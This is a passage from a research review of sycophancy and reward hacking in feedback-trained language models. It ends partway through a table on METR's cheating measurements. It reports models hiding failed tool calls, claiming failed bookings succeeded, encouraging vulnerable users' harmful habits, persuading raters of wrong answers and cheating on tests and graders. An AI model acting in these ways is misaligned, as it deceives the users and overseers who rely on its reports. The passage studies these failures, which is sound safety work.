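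Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, think that counting changed answers confuses how far a suggestion moves a model with how firmly the model held its answer. They measure firmness as the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the model's answer to that of the suggested one. If those probabilities are 60% and 20%, firmness is 1.1, and if they are 95% and 1%, it is 4.6. A suggestion that lowers firmness by 1.5 would overturn the first answer but not the second, although it moved the model equally in both cases.

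The researchers measured 13 versions of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from untuned to released, on multiple-choice questions. Tuning multiplied the typical lead by between 2 and 20. In every untuned model, a suggestion in the prompt raised the probability of the suggested answer, and a suggestion from a professor raised it more than one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Tuning barely changed the ranking of sources. Ten comparisons between types of suggestion, repeated across models and datasets, came out in the same direction before and after tuning in 196 of 200 cases.

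But much of this effect isn't deference. A sentence that mentioned one of the options without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. In the untuned models, the user's opinion added only about one unit of log-odds to the effect of a mention, multiplying the odds by about 2.7. Tuning raised this to between two and four units in three of the model families and left it about the same in the Llama 3.1 family.

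When the user replied to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the untuned models mostly kept their answers. Every tuned model gave up correct answers more often than its untuned version, however firmly it held them. The released models typically abandoned more than half of their loosely held answers and 6–52% of their firmest. When the user named a wrong alternative in the second turn, tuned models switched to it 61–100% of the time, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question.

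Yao and colleagues conclude that earlier researchers disagreed partly because they measured different behaviours. Perez and Wei placed the user's opinion in the prompt, where untuned models already respond to it, while others objected after the model answered. This is persuasive, but it doesn't reconcile the Yao team's results with those of Gupta and colleagues. Both teams put a suggestion before the answer and used several of the same models. One team found that tuned models changed their answers less often than untuned ones, and the other found that they did so far more often. Differences in the prompts may explain the conflict, but neither paper tests this.

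The conversational result also does not show that feedback caused the capitulation, because tuning has several stages. The first is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers and no one compares responses. In the Tülu 3 family, capitulation peaked after that stage and preference training reduced it, whereas in the OLMo 2 family it grew at every stage. Other results that Yao and colleagues cite are also mixed. One team found that capitulation grows mainly during preference training, and another found that small untuned models capitulate about half the time.

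Feedback training is therefore only one cause of sycophancy. Raters reward agreement, and optimisation amplifies sycophancy where the reward model has learned to reward agreement too. But some deference comes from pretraining, and imitating example answers can teach a model to back down before any reward model is involved. Yao and colleagues read only the letter a model chose, without letting it reason first, so the contribution of each stage could differ in larger models that reason before answering.

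### Current models and their users

Newer models are still sycophantic. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that handle both images and text under several kinds of pressure. A plain statement of the wrong answer produced sycophantic answers 57.9% of the time on average, more than an appeal to authority (45.1%) or to what other people think (39.8%). The models also gave in to the plain statement in their written reasoning, at rates from 31.5% (Gemini 3 Flash Preview) to 78.9% (GPT-5.4 Mini). Both are small or fast versions, and their developers' largest models may do better. *SWAY* (2026) tested six models with questions worded as if the answer were already settled. It found sycophancy in moral judgments, preferences and debates, and directly instructing the models to avoid sycophancy sometimes increased it.

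Sycophancy is harder to score in advice, because there is often no right answer for the model to abandon. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with human advisers and found that, on average, the models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often. When the researchers presented a moral conflict from each side in turn, the models sided with whoever was asking in 48% of cases. This is a better test than any single verdict, because a model that tells both sides they are right must be misleading at least one of them.

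These percentages can't be combined into one rate, or compared with those for Claude 1.3, because each depends on how the pressure was worded and which questions were chosen. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five main ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature, but no study that checked whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic. A model that changes its answer when a user objects may be responding sensibly to evidence, particularly if the user knows more about the subject.

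The word "sycophancy" may also cover several mechanisms. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, proposed three modes of sycophancy and compared them across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that read only the text told the modes apart 57.8% of the time, but the model's internal states separated them perfectly from the fourteenth layer onward. Each mode responded most strongly to different inputs, so part of the separation may reflect differences between the situations rather than between kinds of sycophancy. If the modes are distinct, a remedy tested on one may not affect the others.

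There is less evidence about how sycophancy affects users. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Sun and Wang with 224 participants. Participants found a complimentary model less authentic when it shifted its position towards theirs, but they trusted a neutral model more when it did so. Flattery may make people warier than agreement alone does, though the experiment measured what participants thought of the model, not whether they acted on bad advice.

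## Do models learn to mislead the people paid to judge them?

A sycophantic model tells users what they already believe, but a paid evaluator usually has no prior belief about the answer and only has to decide whether it is right. Wen and colleagues tested whether feedback training makes wrong answers more convincing to such evaluators. In one example, their model used impressive statistics to argue for a wrong answer about open-access journals. Their experiment is the most direct test of the question, but other researchers have since found serious faults in its set-up.

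### Two tasks with settled answers

The reading task came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Three to five people with no time limit had established the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues paired the right answer with the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of algorithm problems. The model wrote a Python program for each problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every supplied test, an average of 34 per problem.

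Both policies had about 7 billion parameters and had first learned to imitate example answers. Wen and colleagues then trained them with PPO. For the reading task they tried two reward models. The task-specific one learned from people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions. The general one learned from 38,716 preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots.

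No large set of human verdicts existed for programs, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This rule approximates a hurried rater, since raters in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. Its results correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between raters.

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. Wen and colleagues had already dropped recruits who did badly in a practice round, including some who agreed with every argument the model produced. Raters had three minutes to judge each reading answer with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes to judge each program, on which they could run their own tests. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on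 a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. They did not know whether an answer came from the policy before or after feedback training.

They judged 250 questions for each task. The last column below covers only questions the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
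| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, raters ended up wrong more than half the time, though this counts unsure raters as rejecting the answer.

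*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a later theoretical paper that cites the experiment, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points for the general reward model. Since approval rose by 9.4 points and the raters' error rate by 7.4, nearly all the extra approval must have gone to wrong answers. Approval minus correctness equals the share of all answers that are wrong but approved, minus the share that are right but rejected. The raters' error rate is the sum of those two shares. The wrong-but-approved share must therefore have grown by about 9 points, and the right-but-rejected share must have shrunk by about 2.

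Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of raters in the two reading settings and for 90% in programming, so a few gullible raters could not have produced this result. Raters didn't try less hard either. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after the policy was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

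Wen and colleagues also trained policies on a reward for correctness itself. Correctness rose, and the policies' wrong answers fooled raters much less often than after training on the flawed rewards. On the reading task, the policies' arguments earned no reward, and they were generally unconvincing and left raters unsure. This supports the view that the policies learned to persuade because of flaws in the rewards, not because of reinforcement learning alone.

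### What made the wrong answers convincing

The reading policy invented evidence even before feedback training, but its inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, they were more plausible, and its selective quotations from the passage were better chosen. In one story, the Belphins are robots, but both versions of the policy argued that they were an alien race and quoted the story in support. A rater noticed that the earlier version's quotation didn't rule out that the Belphins were robots, but the later version's quotations convinced a rater.

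Raters also caught the earlier policy contradicting itself, for example by explaining at length why one option was right and then defending the other. After training, the policy argued for one option throughout, and its mistakes about cause and effect became subtler.

After training, wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters relied more on a few tests. In one case, the trained policy's program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test a rater tried.

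The trained policy also made fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first. In one problem, the program must determine whether a cinema clerk can give change to everyone in a queue. The earlier program tried to look up a customer before the first one in the queue, and a rater spotted the mistake in the code. The trained policy's program was also wrong, but it didn't make that mistake and passed five of the rater's tests.

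The programming result is less surprising than it may seem, since the model was rewarded for passing easy tests and the raters mostly wrote easy tests. The reading result seems more worrying because the reward model was trained on ordinary preferences, and no one had designed it to have a particular weakness.

### The missing passages

Earlier researchers had deliberately produced misleading models by instructing them to mislead, training them on bad examples or building an easily exploited reward. Wen and colleagues presented their result as one that "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices", and others took it that way. *The Policy Cliff*, for example, describes it as a "performance illusion" inherent in standard feedback training.

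In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) dispute that the practices were standard. They posted their critique in December 2025, and it then appeared in the 2026 blog track of ICLR, which had published the original paper. They had meant to build on the experiment and began by re-running the reading task with the general reward model. As in the original, the reward model's score rose during training while accuracy slipped.

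But the trained policy gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers, A in some runs and B in others. The starting policy that the original team released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

The training code suggested why. Llama 2, the model behind the reading policy, can take in 4,096 tokens, but the code cut its input to 482, so the policy received only the opening of each story. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the questions. GPT-4o judged that they did not for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. It can make mistakes, but it was a reasonable judge, since it picked the right answer more than 90% of the time when it had the full stories. If its judgments were right, a policy that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed the rest would score only about 56%,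 unless the wording of the options gave something away.

During this training, the reward models scored a question, two possible answers and an argument without receiving the story. The task-specific model had not received the stories even when the original team fitted it to human verdicts. Without the story, a reward model can't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one, and can only score how convincing the argument sounds.

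Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions these choices. An appendix does omit the passage from its list of the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the policy's inputs, so readers could easily have taken both lists as shorthand.

The code for the programming task had milder flaws. It cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the programming result.

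### What changed after the repair

Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2 could not process texts that long, so they replaced it with the newer 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also made the policy reason before it answered instead of justifying its answer afterwards. Their new prompts distinguished word-for-word quotations from inexact ones.

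The accuracy of the answers then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. The reward model's score rose too.

They made several changes at once, so they also tried a run that kept the new model and prompts but removed the stories from the reward model's input and shortened them again for the policy. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which is good evidence that the policy needed the stories to learn to answer correctly. But reward hacking, which they define as a rising score with falling accuracy, did not return. The missing stories therefore can't fully explain the original decline, although the critique's summary attributes it entirely to them. The older model or the older prompts must also have mattered, and no further run tested them separately.

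Chandna and colleagues' definition of reward hacking also leaves out the most important part of Wen and colleagues' finding, that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same. The run with the shortened stories may have produced a policy whose arguments became more persuasive without its accuracy falling. Only human raters could settle this, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They had a small academic budget, and each run with long stories occupied eight specialised processors for about three days. They also did not repair the setting with the task-specific reward model, though they see no reason why it would avoid the same problems.

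### The original team's reply

The first version of the critique included a reply from the original authors. They said the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because the experiment was meant to study the effects of flawed supervision. They called it a "model organism", a system that researchers build with a known defect to study that defect. They had not instructed or trained the policies to deceive, and had not explicitly rewarded deception.

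They explained that leaving out the passage stood in for raters who have no time to check a long article. They added that widely used training software commonly cuts long inputs short, even if the largest companies can afford to avoid this.

This reply is right that a reward can be flawed without anyone intending it to teach deception, and that real raters skim long documents. But the raters in this study had the passage and three minutes to consult it, while the reward model had nothing to check an argument against, so it was a much weaker judge than the people it stood in for. Raters' lack of time also doesn't explain why the policy wasn't given the passage, which left it few ways to raise its score except by sounding right. And the paper had presented its set-up as standard practice, not as a model organism.

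The human measurements hold despite the critique. Raters who could consult the passage approved many more wrong answers after training than before. The experiment shows that a policy trained against a judge that cannot check facts can learn to persuade people of wrong answers even when they can consult the source. It doesn't show how often ordinary feedback training has this effect, because a competent developer would try to give both models the relevant text.

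No one seems to have published a replication of the human study. The closest later evidence comes from *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which compared a model before and after feedback training. The share of its answers given the top rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. Misleading language also became more common. On political questions, vague "weasel words" increased by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, unverified claims by 4.2% and paltering (misleading people with true statements) by 4.1%. These figures fit the original claim, but they count kinds of wording and don't show that a rater accepted a wrong answer as right.

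### When raters see only part of what happened

Both sides of the dispute agree that feedback training can reward misleading behaviour. Chandna and colleagues call this clearly true in theory and accept that it has happened in products trained on ordinary users' reactions. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out the theory for raters who see only part of what happened, as with the robot hand that blocked the camera's view.

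In their simplest example, an assistant has to install a software package called CUDA, and the rater reads only the log, the computer's record of messages. The assistant can add a few characters to the command to discard any error message, so a failed installation leaves nothing in the log. An empty log could also mean that the assistant never tried to install CUDA.

Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6 and no attempt is worth 0. A failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user discovers it later. A rater who sees an empty log thinks a hidden failure and no attempt are equally likely, so the rater values the empty log at −3.

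| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −3 |
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 1.5 |

The assistant should install the package and show any errors. But a reward model that predicted this rater perfectly would learn the values in the last column, and training would favour hiding the errors. That would change only if the rater thought that more than two-thirds of empty logs came from hidden failures. Lang and colleagues call this kind of failure *deceptive inflation*.

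Lang and colleagues' second example shows that more suspicious raters are not a general solution. An assistant has to install NumPy, a mathematics library, and a successful installation normally leaves no message. The assistant can ask for a detailed log, which the user would rather not read. Suppose the user values a quiet success at 6, a success with the long log at 5 and no installation at 0. If the rater believes that an empty log means success only half the time, its expected value to the rater is 3, so the policy learns to produce the long log. The paper calls this *overjustification*, because the policy makes the result worse to prove that it did the work.

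An empty log looks better than the long log if the rater trusts it more than five-sixths of the time. But the assistant can also produce an empty log by doing nothing, which carries no risk of an error message, so it learns to skip the installation. In this example, the quiet installation is never the winning choice, however much the rater trusts an empty log.

The general result follows from simple bookkeeping. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average value of a policy $\pi$, and let $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ be the average value that raters would give it from what they see. Let $E^{+}(\pi)$ be the average amount by which raters overestimate the policy's results, and $E^{-}(\pi)$ the average amount by which they underestimate them. Then

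$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=E^{+}(\pi)-E^{-}(\pi).$$

If the truly best policy doesn't look best to raters, and the one that looks best to them isn't truly best, then moving from the first to the second raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$. The gap $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ grows, so raters must overestimate more, underestimate less, or both. Deceptive inflation is more overestimation with a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$, and overjustification is less underestimation with a lower $J$. For answers that are either right or wrong, $E^{+}$ is the share that are wrong but approved, which grew by about 9 points with Wen and colleagues' general reward model.

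The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater, and that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, based on the value they expect given what they see. It describes the policy that training would reach with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. The argument also extends to methods such as DPO, which skip the reward model. In principle, a rater who knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly would give it the correct average value, even without seeing any log, but real raters rarely know this much about a policy that is still changing.

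Lang and colleagues tested the theory only on the two installation problems, with simulated raters. The policy switched from one behaviour to another where the theory predicted, with four exceptions in the second problem. These tests confirm the calculations but don't show how strong the effect is in language models. By the test set out earlier, the result belongs to machine-learning theory rather than agent theory, because the policy needs no beliefs or goals, although the rater in this model has beliefs.

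A developer who knew what raters believe when they see each log could try to correct the training for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that this can recover the true values only in some cases. In the NumPy example, the ratings contain enough information, and the corrected training led to the quiet installation in both cases they tried. In the CUDA example, a successful log looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. The ratings determine only the average value of those two kinds of success, so training may overvalue success with errors suppressed and still favour hiding errors. The correction failed in one of the two CUDA cases, and the researchers attribute its success in the other to luck.

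### Misleading without lying

Lang and colleagues prove that an incentive to mislead can exist, and Wen and colleagues' raters approved more wrong answers after the model was trained with such an incentive. Neither result shows strategic deception, in which a model internally represents the truth and misleads someone as a means to a goal. Lang and colleagues define "deceptive" more broadly. Under their definition, the policy must cause raters to overestimate its results while earning a higher score, but it need not intend to.

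The faults that Chandna and colleagues found in the reading task make it less likely that the policy was strategically deceiving raters. For most questions, the policy's input included too little of the story to determine the right answer. Arguing for a guess is closer to bluffing in an exam than to lying, although a rater who accepts a wrong answer is equally mistaken in either case.

The programs are a harder case, because the policy received most of the problem descriptions in full. Wen and colleagues tested the policy with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. A similar detector had worked almost perfectly on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to write unsafe code when a trigger appears in the prompt. Wen and colleagues' detector did little better than guessing on the policy from feedback training. The policy may not have represented its programs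 as wrong, or it may have done so in a form that the detector could not read. The test doesn't show which, but it does show that a detector's success on deliberately trained deception is a poor guide to whether it will find misleading behaviour that emerges unintentionally.

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) looked more directly for deliberate faking, in which a model appears to comply with a harmful request but gives a subtly wrong answer. Across six models from two families, those trained only to imitate examples faked slightly more often than those with preference training, but the difference was not statistically significant. Six models are too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

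## What happens when users' approval is the reward

On the reading task, Wen and colleagues' evaluators had instructions, a passage to check answers against and higher pay for correct verdicts. Someone who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up usually has none of these. Users decide what the button means, and nobody has asked them to put accuracy ahead of encouragement. They also have a personal stake in the answer, because it may concern their own essay, illness or marriage.

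A paid annotator usually compares two answers to the same prompt, whereas a user reacts to one answer or, far more often, doesn't react at all. The policy also has more information about a user than about an annotator. Annotators mostly grade answers to other people's prompts, so a policy can only learn tricks that work on annotators on average. A user's own messages, and any notes the product keeps from earlier chats, can show what that person will reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider this extra information the main reason user feedback is easier to exploit. They note an exception for annotators who chat with the model themselves, as some of Anthropic's did.

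Developers still have good reasons to want user feedback. It costs them nothing, and annotators' instructions reflect the developers' idea of a good answer. The Meta paper *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that expert annotators may not share everyday users' priorities. That is a fair point about tone or length, but a weaker argument when a user wants to hear that one more bet will win back the money they lost.

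### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams and colleagues trained Llama 3, in its 8-billion-parameter version, on the reactions of simulated users. Doing this with real people would have been expensive and, given the topics, possibly unethical. They built four settings:

- a therapy chatbot, whose users want to give in to a habit such as gambling
- a booking assistant, whose booking tool always fails without the user seeing the error
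- an adviser to people who are undecided about trying something harmful
- a chatbot that answers political questions

A language model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. Of every 160 conversations, the researchers treated the ten with the highest ratings as thumbs-up and the ten with the lowest as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They then trained the policy with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), a relative of DPO that learns from single answers labelled good or bad instead of comparisons between answers. They repeated the process with new conversations from the updated policy.

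The starting model had been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all cases outside the advice setting. Harmful answers appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. When a simulated user, a pharmacist, considered selling her pharmacy's medication to pay for lottery tickets, the trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so that no one would notice. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, much like the assistant that hides error messages in Lang and colleagues' example. The adviser left out the drawbacks of whatever the user was considering, and the political chatbot agreed strongly with extreme views. Three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after this training.

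These results follow partly from the experiment's design, because the researchers had prompted the simulated users to reward such answers. The advice setting is especially artificial, since users who took the harmful step always had a good experience. In a more informative experiment, the researchers had most users reward good advice.

### Finding the two per cent

In the therapy setting, the researchers made as few as 2% of users easy to sway and had the other 98% reward sound advice. The chatbot received notes on each user's character, which described the easily swayed users as gullible or overdependent on the therapist and the others as independent. The ratings below are invented to illustrate what training rewards in such a population.

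| What the chatbot does | Rating from the 2% | Rating from the 98% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone's habit | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only the 2% | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower the average rating, so a policy that couldn't tell users apart would give sound advice. A policy that can tell them apart gets the highest average rating by harming only the vulnerable ones. The trained model did this, encouraging the easily swayed users and behaving properly with nearly everyone else. In the invented example, the average rating rises by only a tenth of a point, so a developer watching the average would hardly notice.

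The model could also learn to target easily swayed users without notes about their gullibility. In a test with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes differed only in that one group liked red and the other blue, and the model learned to exploit the red group faster than it had learned from the notes about character. When there were no notes and users' opening messages were identical, the model had to work out each user's type from the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with the easily swayed users and 20% of those with the others.

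Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before answering. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user and rarely mentioned exploiting a weakness. The researchers acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so these texts don't settle whether the behaviour was strategic deception. To behave this way, the model needed only to associate certain cues with the answers that earned approval.

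### Safeguards and tests that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training. Even when this data made up 75% of the total, harmful behaviour fell only a little. They then used GPT-4o mini to remove conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting.

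The booking assistant responded worst to the filter. It stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter missed this, although its input included the failed tool call and its instructions gave hiding errors as an example of deception. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the policy still became harmful after learning only from borderline cases that the filter had let through.

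Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. The researchers ran two of the sycophancy tests that Sharma, Tong and colleagues had introduced in 2023, along with a test for toxic language. Many of the trained models scored about the same as the original, and the model trained with 2% easily swayed users showed no difference. The tests consist of quiz questions, requests for comments on poems and arguments, and sentences to finish, so they contain few of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. Models also trained on safety data scored better than before on some tests but were about as harmful in the therapy setting.

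A developer could look for the behaviour by having another model review answers to the training prompts. This caught blatant harm but not the subtler steering in the booking and advice settings. Outside testers usually can't use this method because they don't have the training prompts.

The experiment shows what training does if some users reward harmful answers and leave clues about who they are. It can't establish how many real users are like that, or whether their reactions would be strong and consistent enough to train on.

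### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A real case occurred on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), published the next week, attributed this behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May.

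According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A small change in weighting can reverse what training favours. Suppose that flattery costs an answer 1 point on the main reward and gains it 2 points on predicted thumbs-up, and that the developer multiplies the second score by a weight $w$ before adding it to the first. Flattery then changes the total by

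$$-1 + 2w,$$

which is negative below $w=0.5$ and positive above it. By the covariance account of sycophancy, optimisation would reduce flattery on one side of that line and amplify it on the other. OpenAI has not published its actual weights. Its first account also describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down as signals it already used to teach its models, so it is unclear how much of the reward was new.

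OpenAI's evaluations of the updated model's behaviour generally looked good, and in A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen users, people seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

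Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report a more specific warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *The New York Times*, and three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about the model's sycophancy before the release. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review, but the employees' version suggests that people at OpenAI had noticed the problem and the company decided to trust its metrics.

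Users complained almost immediately that the model praised them too much. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded there was a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The previous version also had the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them.

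OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned an early trial for volunteers, and said it would give more weight to testers' impressions and to users' long-term satisfaction. The effect of that last change depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people who tried the sycophantic version were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily, so a measure based on return visits might have favoured it too.

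The GPT-4o case is good evidence that real users' reactions favour flattery enough to matter, and that a flattering model can pass a large company's release process. The simulation could not have established either point. The case is weaker evidence about training on annotators' judgments, which Chandna and colleagues consider different in important ways.

But the cause is less certain than the failure. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Testing this would require training the same update without the new reward and comparing the two models, and OpenAI has published no such comparison. It has also not published how much more often the model flattered people or by how much it won the A/B tests. Neither account addresses whether the model treated vulnerable users differently, and only OpenAI has the conversations needed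 to find out.

### Measurements from live products

Meta has published some of the numbers missing from OpenAI's case. Users of its chatbot can mark a message with a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these hearts from a million examples. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts (0, 0.1 and 0.3). Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

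| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The smaller increase is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%, and even that interval assumes that prompts are independent, although one user may send many. Safety scores fell in both trained versions. Han and colleagues say the method maintains helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in helpfulness.

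The farewells look like a case of causal Goodhart. Users often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The most strongly trained version sometimes said goodbye over and over to users who had not finished. But real hearts kept rising at both weights, so the reward model was still tracking them. The responses got worse in ways that hearts don't measure. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The researchers found a more cheerful tone but did not test for sycophancy.

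A reward based on what users do, rather than what they say they like, has similar problems. In a 2026 post, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, described training its model on signals from live use. Edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, the model also learned to issue broken commands to avoid bad rewards, and to put off risky edits by asking needless questions. The figures are Cursor's own, but the company had little reason to invent the faults.

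Neither company's measurements show whether users are later glad of the answers they approved. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, come closer, though they studied existing conversations with Claude and did not train a model. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, such as those in which the assistant confirmed that someone was being persecuted. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. People who seek validation may rate more generously, so this doesn't prove that users approved because of the risky content.

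Some users soon regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and a later rating might have recorded that. Most of those who had acted on false beliefs that Claude supported went on believing them, so asking them for a later rating would not have helped. Sharma, McCain and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using prompts written for the test. It also sometimes preferred the riskier answer, so adding a conventional reward to users' ratings would not reliably offset their preference for such answers.

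## What more capable models do to automatic graders

Much of today's training involves no human judge. A developer sets a task, such as repairing a program, and another program or a second language model grades the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which Gao and colleagues published in 2022, did not cover adversarial Goodhart, the deliberate manipulation of a proxy. They thought later models would plausibly be capable of it, and that their curves might then break down, perhaps abruptly. They noted that Pan and colleagues had already seen sudden transitions in some reinforcement-learning environments.

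### Grading by program and by model

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists three sources of proxy rewards: human annotations, labels from AI systems and programs that check answers. Reward models come from human annotations. A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code and compares its output with the expected output. It isn't trained on human ratings, and odd phrasing doesn't affect its result. But it checks only the cases that someone wrote down, so Wen and colleagues' policy could earn its reward with wrong programs. A model grader marks an answer against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. It can grade work that no program can check, but it may misjudge a criterion or accept a false account of the work.

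The actions available to the policy have changed too. The policies in Gao and colleagues' study could only submit text. An agent, a model that works through many steps with tools such as a command line, may be able to look for the expected answer or interfere with what the grader receives.

A policy can end up cheating without targeting the grader, because a pass-or-fail grader gives an undetected cheat the same reward as a correct answer. Suppose a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0 and the KL penalty has strength $\beta=0.1$. The optimal policy then multiplies the weight of every passing answer by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. The starting shares below are invented.

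| Task | Correct answers | Undetected cheats | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | 10% → 91% | 1% → 9% | 89% → 0.04% |
| Impossible | 0% → 0% | 0.1% → 96% | 99.9% → 4% |

On the solvable task, cheating grows ninefold even though the grader never scores it above honest work. On the impossible task, only cheating can earn a reward. Real training can be worse, because policy updates can favour cheats over correct answers that earn the same reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, derives conditions under which this happens.

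### Cheating on tests

In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that tests new AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

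The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
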